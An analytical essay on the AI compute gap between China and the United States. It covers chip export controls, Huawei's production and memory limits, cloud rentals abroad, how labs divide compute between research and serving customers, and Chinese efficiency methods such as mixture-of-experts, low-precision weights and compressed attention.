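American export controls cover both finished AI chips and the machines and components China would need to make comparable chips itself. The limits on finished chips have changed several times. Nvidia sold the H20 in China until April 2025, when the US government tightened controls on that chip too. Official Nvidia exports then paused, and Huawei became China's largest source of new AI compute by advertised speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

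The H200 was a much better chip than anything Nvidia could previously sell to China. It calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. They would also have more than doubled China's total compute, which was about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

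After President Trump agreed to the chip sales, a new US rule opened the way for them in early 2026. Janet Egan, who co-wrote an analysis of the rule at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that it would "significantly boost China's AI capabilities". But Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips, and the conditional approvals that Liu reported came later.

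Export records that a House committee released in November show that American officials licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so they do not establish that any of the chips arrived.

Many of the H200s seem not to have reached mainland China. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

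China's shortage is thus partly its own government's choice. Those 600,000 chips would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by about 30%. They would have narrowed the gap with the United States much less, since Nvidia produces the same amount of compute in about ten days at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026.

### Why China cannot make enough chips

Reported demand for Chinese-made AI chips in 2026 was about 4 million, while suppliers delivered about 3 million. Huawei, the leading supplier, postponed foreign sales because of this shortage, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

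If the missing million chips were as fast as Huawei's average chip, they would add about 590,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much compute as the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing could have met most of the shortfall by letting the H200s in, if Chinese customers were willing to use them in place of the missing chips.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The average Nvidia chip is about seven times as fast by its specifications, so Huawei would produce roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. Google added about 2 million H100-equivalents in its own TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which is more than twice the compute Huawei is expected to produce in the whole year.

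The difference in speed starts with the lithography machines that Yao mentioned, because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced ones. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. More transistors allow a chip to do more calculations at once.

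Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If a factory left an average of one random defect in every five square centimetres, about 26% of 665-square-millimetre pieces would have no defects, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre pieces. Huawei's 2025 flagship used two pieces of about the larger size, many of them reportedly made in Taiwan. For its 2026 chips, which depend much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the pieces to about the smaller size. Somala thinks it probably did so to get more working chips from each wafer.

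Memory is currently an even tighter limit. A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so leading AI chips sit beside high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Chinese manufacturers have only begun to produce it in quantity.

Huawei therefore has to get memory for its chips from several sources. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, about 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that was either stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use memory smuggled more recently. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

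Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This forecast reaches the top of Lin's range, but it applies only to new chips and only if China loses access to foreign memory.

More memory alone would not be enough. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it expects the compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte to grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. Huawei plans to stack processors vertically to get around its lithography problem, but the first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, near the end of the period Lin was asked about.

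Huawei competes best at connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips with very fast connections, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. Shilov describes new Huawei clusters of 15,488 chips. A larger system can make up for slower chips, but it uses more electricity and many more of the scarce chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. It sends its data and programs over the internet and gets back a trained model. Estimates based on where chips are located count those chips as Malaysian, and Epoch AI's ownership figures credit them to their owner. The sevenfold figure therefore understates how much compute Chinese labs can use.

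It is hard to know how much compute Chinese companies rent from the cloud. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, gives about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026, half of all the compute that was in China at the end of 2025, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The 9 million figure is an upper limit, not a likely amount.

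The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid restrictions on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there, including foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American customers.

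Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the time to a new model depended only on compute, a doubling would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its compute abroad. In practice, a lab can train smaller models or improve its methods, so the predicted delay is less certain than the loss of chips.

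The rule is so new that its effects are not yet clear. They will depend largely on which contracts count as significant and how many licences officials grant. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds consider a US government that trades away controls in negotiations with China and one that enforces them strictly, but they think something in between is more likely. Lin made his forecast ten months before the rule, when Chinese labs could still rent these chips, so strict enforcement would make the compute gap wider than the one he described.

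### Idle chips

Some Chinese data centres cannot find enough customers. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. More recently, Epoch AI found a reported rack occupancy of about 76% in the Horinger area. Occupancy measures how many racks are filled, not how many chips are in use, and Epoch AI accounts for the empty racks in its estimate of Huawei's compute there.

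Lin's complaint about scarcity can be true even though some capacity sits idle, because labs cannot easily use just any AI chip. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that exchange results constantly. A thousand older chips in each of fifty towns cannot do the same job, because the connections between the towns are far too slow. The older chips could run smaller models for local customers, if the software supports them and the customers exist.

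The national totals count these chips whether or not anyone uses them. If many Chinese chips are idle or badly connected, the gap in usable compute is wider than the sevenfold estimate. American companies have idle chips too, so how much the gap changes depends on the difference in utilisation between the two countries, which nobody has measured well. Huawei's decision to put off foreign sales suggests that its newer chips are not idle.

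## How serving customers takes compute from research

Lin also claimed that Chinese labs used most of their compute to serve customers, while American labs put a huge amount into research on future models. But two Chinese startups spent far more on research than on serving users in 2025, according to their accounts. Alibaba may well have fitted his description, though, and other Chinese companies seem to have moved closer to it in 2026 as demand grew.

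### Why research has to wait

A company cannot quickly add chips. New ones take months to arrive, and export controls keep Chinese companies from buying many of the chips they want. A chip being used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time.

Someone who asks a shopping assistant about a parcel expects a reply within seconds, but a researcher can usually postpone an experiment by a week without anyone outside the company noticing. When requests increase, managers therefore have good reason to take chips from research.

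This is especially true at a cloud company such as Alibaba. A company can limit how much people use a free chatbot, but if Alibaba Cloud did the same to a paying customer, it could break a contract, and the customer's own product might stop working. That customer could then move to a competitor and take its other cloud business with it. Neglecting delivery therefore hurts the company immediately, while the effects of neglecting research may not appear until the next model comes out.

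Serving customers also requires spare capacity. If customers need 800 chips at the busiest time of day and 300 at night, the company has to have 800, even though 500 of them are free at night.

Experiments are the easiest kind of research to cut. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the training runs that produced published models accounted for about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Zhipu and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to work such as testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released.

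A lab that loses some of its research compute can still finish its next model, but it will have tested fewer ideas first. The damage may go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody knows which of the experiments it skipped would have worked.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose lab A has 100 units of compute and uses 60% for research, while lab B has 10 units and uses 20%. Lab A then has 60 units for research and lab B has 2, so a 10-to-1 gap in total compute becomes a 30-to-1 gap in research compute.

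The general rule is:

research ratio = total ratio × (lab A's research share ÷ lab B's research share)

Here the research gap is 10 × (60% ÷ 20%) = 30 to 1. If the total gap were 100 to 1, lab B would have one unit and use 0.2 units for research, so the research gap would be 300 to 1.

In this example, a lab's total compute matters more than how the lab divides it. If lab B stopped serving customers and used all 10 units for research, lab A would still have six times as much research compute.

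Growth in demand also reduces Lab B's research compute by a much larger share. Suppose both labs' customers need 10% more compute and neither lab can get more chips. Lab A's delivery rises from 40 units to 44, and its research falls from 60 to 56, a loss of about 7%. Lab B's delivery rises from 8 units to 8.8, and its research falls from 2 to 1.2, a loss of 40%. The gap in research compute grows from 30 to 1 to about 47 to 1.

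The gap in research compute can also be narrower than the gap in total compute, if the smaller lab, B, uses a larger share of its compute for research than lab A does.

### What the accounts show

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose much of this when they listed in Hong Kong, and Epoch AI compared their figures with press reports of Anthropic's spending. Epoch AI separately estimated OpenAI's spending from documents the company had shown to investors.

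| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Zhipu, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The American figures are less reliable than the Chinese ones. OpenAI's investor documents dated from September 2024, so they included a projection for the end of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company had spread some research costs over time. For Anthropic, Epoch AI worked out inference costs from a reported profit margin.

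The Chinese figures are somewhat uncertain too. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's research compute as $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, almost the same as the table gives for only nine of those months. If the company spent the $141 million evenly over the year, its research share would be about 74% instead of 79%. The same adjustment would lower Zhipu's share to about 92%.

Both startups therefore spent mostly on research, and Zhipu devoted a much larger share to it than either American lab did. If Anthropic had ten times as much compute as Zhipu, it would have only about 6.3 times as much for research, based on the shares in the table. Lin's claim was wrong if he meant Chinese labs in general.

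A lab may use a high share of its compute for research simply because it has few customers. Zhipu's revenue was $27 million in the first half of 2025 and MiniMax's was $53 million in nine months, compared with about $4.5 billion for Anthropic for the full year. Both Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, and people who run these on their own machines don't add to the developer's inference costs.

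The startups' research also depends partly on other companies serving customers. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and rents from cloud suppliers, several of them Chinese. When one of these suppliers rents chips to MiniMax for an experiment, it is serving a customer, but the chips are being used for research. Cloud companies could therefore use most of their compute to serve customers while a good deal of that compute still went towards new Chinese models.

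### How the shares have changed

Both startups were small in the period the accounts cover, but their sales soon grew. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, reports full-year 2025 revenue of $79 million at MiniMax and about $105 million at Zhipu. MiniMax must therefore have earned about $26 million in the last quarter, up from an average of $18 million in the previous three. Zhipu earned nearly three-quarters of its revenue in the second half of the year. These figures do not show how either company divided its compute, but more sales usually mean more requests to answer.

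A more direct estimate for Moonshot AI comes from an industry expert cited by Kong (2026) in the *21st Century Business Herald*, a Chinese business newspaper. The expert told investors that the company's ratio of training to inference compute had reached 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026. Training would then use only a quarter of Moonshot's compute, close to what Lin described. However, the expert is unnamed and may not have counted smaller experiments as training.

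Anthropic was still spending most of its compute on research at that time. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If Moonshot's research share was 25% and Anthropic's was over 50%, the ratio between their research compute was more than twice the ratio between their total compute.

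Research's share of OpenAI's compute has fallen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that the company split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. But its spending on research compute grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A growing company can serve many more customers and do more research at the same time if it can get enough new chips.

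The evidence supports what Lin said about American labs. They put a great deal of compute into research, even though they have far more customers than the Chinese startups.

### Whether Alibaba is different

Alibaba has not published a comparable breakdown. The main evidence is Lin's statement, in ChinaTalk's translation, that delivery consumed "the vast majority of our compute". His account is plausible because Alibaba, unlike Zhipu or MiniMax, runs a large cloud business.

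However, Lin may not have been comparing similar companies. Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models, both in its own products and to its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI exclude that work. If Lin was talking about all of Alibaba's compute, a fairer comparison would be with an American company that has both a lab and a cloud business.

Google is one such company. Epoch AI's median estimate is that its lab, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for research and inference together at the end of 2025. Xie (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site DoNews, puts Google's total at about 5 million. By these estimates, Google DeepMind used about a third of the company's AI compute, and the rest went to cloud customers and Google's other products. Google therefore also uses most of its compute for things other than research on new models.

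Google's lab is still much better off, because a third of Google's compute is nearly as much as all of China had. An American cloud company can serve its customers first and have more compute left for research than a Chinese competitor has in total.

If Lin meant only the compute that Alibaba had given the Qwen team, the comparison with OpenAI is more direct, and the position he described is worse. If the team used 20% of its compute for research, compared with OpenAI's 50% in 2025, a tenfold gap in total compute would become a 25-fold gap in research compute. If "the vast majority" meant 90%, leaving 10% for research, the gap would be 50-fold. Lin never gave a percentage, so nobody outside the company can say which estimate is closer.

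Alibaba has since put research and delivery under the same management. In March 2026 it combined five units, including Tongyi Lab, into Alibaba Token Hub, which reports directly to chief executive Eddie Wu. According to Gordon, Wu told staff that the group's mission was to "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens". Shared management could help Alibaba decide more quickly who gets the chips, but research still has to compete with delivery for them.

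### Delays and limits in 2026

Tencent gave the clearest sign that a compute shortage was holding back new models. Kong reports that after the company's third quarter, its president, Martin Lau, said it was short of both rented and self-built compute and would need longer to release the next version of its Hunyuan model. Citing someone close to the company, Kong adds that Tencent has decided to cut some loss-making businesses to free up money for chips.

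Lau had some motive to blame chips for the late model, since a shortage is easier to admit than research mistakes. But Tencent had spent nearly as much on capital investment in nine months as in the previous three years combined, so it was clearly trying hard to get more compute.

Wu expects the shortage to last another two years and to peak during that time. Alibaba sells compute, so a forecast of scarcity may encourage customers to sign up early. But the forecast also implies that Alibaba will have to turn some customers away, which cloud companies do not like to publicize.

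DeepSeek has been limiting its free service. Since 16 November, according to Kong, free users have been able to enter only about 40,000 Chinese characters at a time and have reached a usage limit after less than two hours of continuous use. They also cannot resume a long conversation after seven days of inactivity. The platform has had at least eight outages since October, one lasting nearly five hours. Outages can have many causes, so the usage limits are better evidence of a compute shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said publicly several times that lack of compute holds the company back.

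Price rises are harder to interpret. By April 2026, Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu were raising prices for their models and cloud services. Gordon links the increases to pressure to make money from AI, though a company short of chips might also raise prices to reduce demand.

A delay of a few months matters because labs release new models so quickly. An executive in the computing industry told Kong that Chinese labs took about six months to produce a new model version in 2025, using clusters of 10,000 H200s. By 2026, foreign labs with larger clusters of newer chips had cut this to two or three months. The executive thought a Chinese lab that took four or five months would quickly fall behind and might lose its investors.

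### The demand Lin had not yet seen

Earlier in the same panel, Lin said that American companies selling access to their models had been surprised by how many tokens programmers used, and that this level of demand "hasn't yet materialized in China", according to Geopolitechs. This seems to conflict with his complaint that delivery took up nearly all of the compute.

Both statements could be true if the stock of chips was small enough. In the worked example, lab B's customers use 8 units and lab A's use 40, but serving customers takes twice as large a share of lab B's compute.

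Demand soon grew. China's National Data Administration reported that the country processed about 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. A report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other organisations put the figure for June at about 500 trillion. The two sources may count tokens differently, and a small model uses much less compute per token than a large one, so compute use did not necessarily grow as fast as the token counts.

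Coding has helped increase demand for inference, and Kong reports that users are now willing to pay for programming help from Zhipu's and Moonshot's models. Agents have also increased demand, because a task that once took a few thousand tokens can take hundreds of thousands when an agent works through it in many steps. One industry expert had expected inference to overtake training in China in 2027, but it grew much faster than he or she expected. Lin said that delivery was crowding out research, and this was probably true of more Chinese companies at the end of 2026 than when he said it.

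### American companies are short of compute too

Tunguz, an American investor, has collected statements from executives about the shortage in the United States. In February 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was out of GPUs. A month later, Safra Catz of Oracle said her company was still turning customers away or asking them to wait. Lip-Bu Tan, the head of Intel, said in February 2026 that he expected no relief until 2028, about when Wu expects the Chinese shortage to ease.

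American and Chinese companies are short of compute for partly different reasons. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in October 2025 that the company might have chips in storage that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings ready for them. Chinese companies have plenty of electricity but too few good chips.

Anthropic has dealt with its compute shortage by paying more, which lowered its profit margin. In China, a similar shortage might have delayed a model instead. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $9.9 billion in the third. According to Sacra, a company that analyses private firms, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72 over that period, and Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

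Even American labs cannot always buy enough compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists access to compute as a major risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of its capacity, but they also compete with it and could put their own needs first. Anthropic is now arranging to lease data centres itself, partly to depend less on these suppliers.

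American shortages therefore weaken Lin's contrast somewhat. He suggested that rich labs could be wasteful with GPUs, but they too have to choose between serving customers and doing research. They still have far more chips to divide between the two, and they can buy or rent additional ones more easily.

### What can make room for research

Chinese companies can free their best chips for research by using domestic ones to serve customers. After studying 1,604 Chinese job ads, Epoch AI guessed that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pretrain large models. An industry source told Kong that DeepSeek trained its V4 model mostly on rented H200s and used Huawei chips mainly for inference. ByteDance reportedly planned to buy 50,000 chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar to run its Doubao chatbot, according to Xie.

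In the worked example, lab B uses 8 of its 10 units for delivery. If it bought enough domestic chips to handle half of that work, its research compute would rise from 2 units to 6, a large gain for a lab that could not get more chips suitable for training.

But the domestic chips may be expensive to use. The same source told Kong that running Zhipu's GLM model on Chinese servers from before 2026 could cost twice what Zhipu charges for the tokens. That estimate excludes newer systems that connect many chips into one machine, which should be more efficient.

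Domestic chips also cannot yet replace the foreign data centres where, according to Kong, Chinese companies have done most of their largest pretraining runs. The American rule of November 2026 threatens their access to these centres, although it gives existing services 90 days to adjust. Companies that lose access could have enough chips to serve their customers and still be unable to train their next models.

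More efficient inference has the same effect as extra chips. If lab B's engineers halved the compute needed for each request, delivery would fall from 8 units to 4, and the lab would again have 6 for research. But customers may respond by making more requests. If they made twice as many, delivery would return to 8 units and research to 2. The rapid growth in Chinese token use suggests that new demand can use up a great deal of the compute saved.

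Researchers can also use the chips that customers leave free at night. This works well for small experiments that finish by morning. It is much less useful for training a very large model, because the lab would have to stop the run every morning and restart it every night, losing much of each day. Such a run can occupy 10,000 or more chips for months.

Serving customers can also help fund research. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about twice what it spent on compute for all purposes. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 covered only about 15% of the cost of its research compute, so investors paid for most of its research. More paying customers would make such a company less dependent on investors, but export controls would still limit how many chips it could buy.

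Customers also supply data. According to Geopolitechs's transcript, Yao told the panel that Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, was training on data from its users every few hours. He thought Tencent could learn in a similar way from its own engineers, because their real programming and debugging were far more useful than artificial examples. For a company that does this, some of the compute used to serve customers also produces training data for its next model.

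Companies that give their models away miss some of this benefit. Gordon reports that Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Moonshot did not need the chips to serve all of Cursor's users, but Cursor, rather than Moonshot, could see how those users worked and train on the results.

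## Whether scarcity can produce better methods

Lin hoped that a shortage of chips, though a disadvantage, might lead to real innovation, because labs that are short of chips have to fit their algorithms closely to their machines. Most news reports left out this part of his answer. Chinese labs have published methods that save a great deal of compute, which helps explain why they are further behind American labs in chip supply than in the quality of their models. But because the methods are published, labs with more chips can use them too.

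### The chip Alibaba did not design

Lin gave an example of missing this opportunity. According to ChinaTalk's transcript, Alibaba's chip team asked him in 2021 whether models would still be Transformers in three years, and whether they would still be multimodal. A Transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, and a multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. The team needed three years to bring out a chip. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then.

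Lin and the chip designers had explained their work to each other, but neither side had understood. In January 2026 he was still at Alibaba, and the models were still multimodal Transformers. "I deeply regret that I didn't push them harder back then," he told the panel.

Chip designers have to decide years in advance how to divide the silicon between calculation and memory, and which kinds of numbers the chip will multiply fastest. If they know what future models will need, they can leave out circuits that those models won't use. A Chinese company could then get more from each chip, even if its factories could not match the best foreign ones.

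Knowing in 2021 that the Transformer would survive might have helped less than Lin's regret suggests, because a chip designer would also have needed to know about the large changes to its internal design. Leading Chinese models now use only a small part of their parameters for each word, store many parameters at very low precision and keep a compressed record of the text they have processed.

### Using part of a model at a time

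An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores every expert, and only the highest-scoring experts process the token. The model then combines their results.

Google researchers published a large language model of this kind in 2017. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). It therefore needed about one-eighteenth as many calculations per token as a dense model of the same size.

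Newer models are larger and use an even smaller share of their parameters. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion and activates 104 billion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examines K3's published configuration, notes that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts.

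The saving is smaller than these ratios suggest, because a dense model with as many parameters would probably be more capable. The chips also have to hold every expert in memory, including the idle ones, and send tokens between chips that hold different experts. DeepSeek wrote software that lets a chip calculate while data is still travelling. This is the kind of joint work on algorithms and infrastructure that Lin had in mind.

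### Coarser numbers

A computer can store a parameter with 16, 8 or 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the model loses precision, but the parameters take up a quarter of the memory they would at 16 bits. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits and 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits. DeepSeek uses 4 bits only for the experts, so it saves slightly less than that.

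Rounding a finished model so coarsely can damage it. DeepSeek instead applies the rounding during the last stage of training, while the model can still adjust to it.

On current chips, multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. DeepSeek already saves memory by using 4-bit numbers, but they will save computing time only if somebody builds a suitable chip.

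### Cheaper attention for long texts

Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones. For every token, the model stores a key, which it uses to judge the token's relevance, and a value, which holds the token's content. It compares each new token with all the stored keys. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work, because there are twice as many tokens and each has about twice as many earlier ones to be compared with. The store of keys and values, called the KV cache, also grows with the text.

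DeepSeek-V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers then select the most relevant merged entries, while others merge far more tokens into each entry and read every entry. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in V4-Flash, the smaller version, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1. For a text of a million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries.

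DeepSeek reports that, for a text of that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the calculations per token and 10% of the cache that its earlier model V3.2 needed. The reduction is much smaller for short texts, where attention accounts for little of the computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a successor that compresses the cache further.

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a record of fixed size. For each new token, a layer looks up what the record already holds under the token's key, compares it with the token's value and writes only the difference. Older information gradually fades. The record takes no more memory after a million tokens than after a thousand, but it cannot preserve every detail. Kimi K3 therefore uses this method in 69 of its 93 layers and full attention in the other 24. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot told the January summit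 that the company's new design ran six to ten times as fast as full attention and did better on long tasks.

Yang also reported that Moonshot's models learned about twice as much from each token when trained with Muon, an optimiser, which is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A lab could therefore reach the same result with half the text, and so roughly half the compute.

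### How much compute went into each model

The formula behind the earlier estimate for Qwen3 counts about six calculations per active parameter for each training token. Two, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and the other four are used to compute how to adjust the parameters.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion calculations, or 9.7 × 10²⁴. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have taken 33 times as many. The formula leaves out attention and the training after pretraining, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

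The formula cannot be used for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, because the company has not disclosed the model's parameter count, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. But OpenAI said the training run was its largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next.

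Each of these chips can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second at 16-bit precision. If 100,000 of them ran for three months at 35% of that speed, they did about 7 × 10²⁶ calculations. The three months and the 35% are guesses, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Model | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, a speculative estimate |
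| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Formula |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 1 × 10²⁵ | Formula |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Formula, if Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 7 × 10²⁶ | Number of chips, if the run took three months |

By these estimates, Astra took about 70 times as much compute as V4-Pro and 35 times as much as Kimi K3, but the differences in ability look much smaller. This contrast is the best evidence for the hopeful half of Lin's answer. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The newsletter article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on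 12 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model costs, though. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covered only the training of R1's base model and left out earlier research and experiments. A larger run doesn't always produce a better model either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5.

Low prices are weaker evidence of better methods. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, argue that constraints have pushed Chinese companies towards efficiency. But they also mention AI engineers who earn about $57,000 a year, discounted land and cheap electricity, which would all lower costs without any new idea. Efficiency also doesn't always lead to low prices. Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount product, and it seems to have used its savings partly to build a larger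 model, since K3 activates nearly three times as many parameters as R1.

### Whether rivals absorb the savings

A method helps a smaller lab catch up only if larger labs benefit less from it. Suppose lab A has ten times as much compute as lab B. If lab B finds a way to halve the compute a model needs, the effective gap falls to five to one. Once lab A adopts the method, the gap is ten to one again.

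Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses this argument to explain why better methods probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Large labs can also run more experiments and pay researchers more, and some discoveries save more compute in larger training runs.

Smaller labs can copy their competitors too. Epoch AI points out that most research compute goes into finding out what works, so a lab that learns this from somebody else could repeat the result with a fraction of the compute. But the lab still has to spend perhaps three months training its own model, while its competitors keep improving theirs.

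Published methods spread to other labs, usually within a year or two. Keller Jordan and colleagues described Muon in 2024, Moonshot used it for Kimi K2 in 2025, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4 in 2026. The full-attention layers in Kimi K3 use a version of a compression method that DeepSeek published in 2024.

Moonshot's Delta Attention has a similar history. It refines Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in December 2024 and Alibaba used in Qwen3-Next. Ten months after Yang described Moonshot's version at the summit, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared the two methods directly in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Mathematics scores were about two to six percentage points higher with Moonshot's method, and the AliceAI developers adopted it.

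The leading American labs keep their designs secret, so it is harder to tell what they have adopted, but response times give a clue. A September 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that the delay before an answer grew almost in proportion to the length of the text for Claude 5 models, but with the square of the length for GPT-5.6. Anthropic may therefore have been using a form of attention that needs less compute, whether borrowed or its own, while OpenAI apparently had not made the same change. That fits Lin's remark that rich labs have little incentive to optimise. OpenAI could still have a large reduction in compute available.

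Some of the work that scarcity forces on Chinese labs has no value to anyone with better chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a Shanghai AI conference, describes engineers spending time adapting models to Chinese chips. DeepSeek tries to reduce this work by writing chip programs in TileLang, a language that hides many of the hardware's details. Even if this succeeds, it will mostly make up for a disadvantage that OpenAI never had.

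### Training on American models' outputs

A lab can also save compute by training its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, a method AI researchers loosely call distillation. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller Qwen models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

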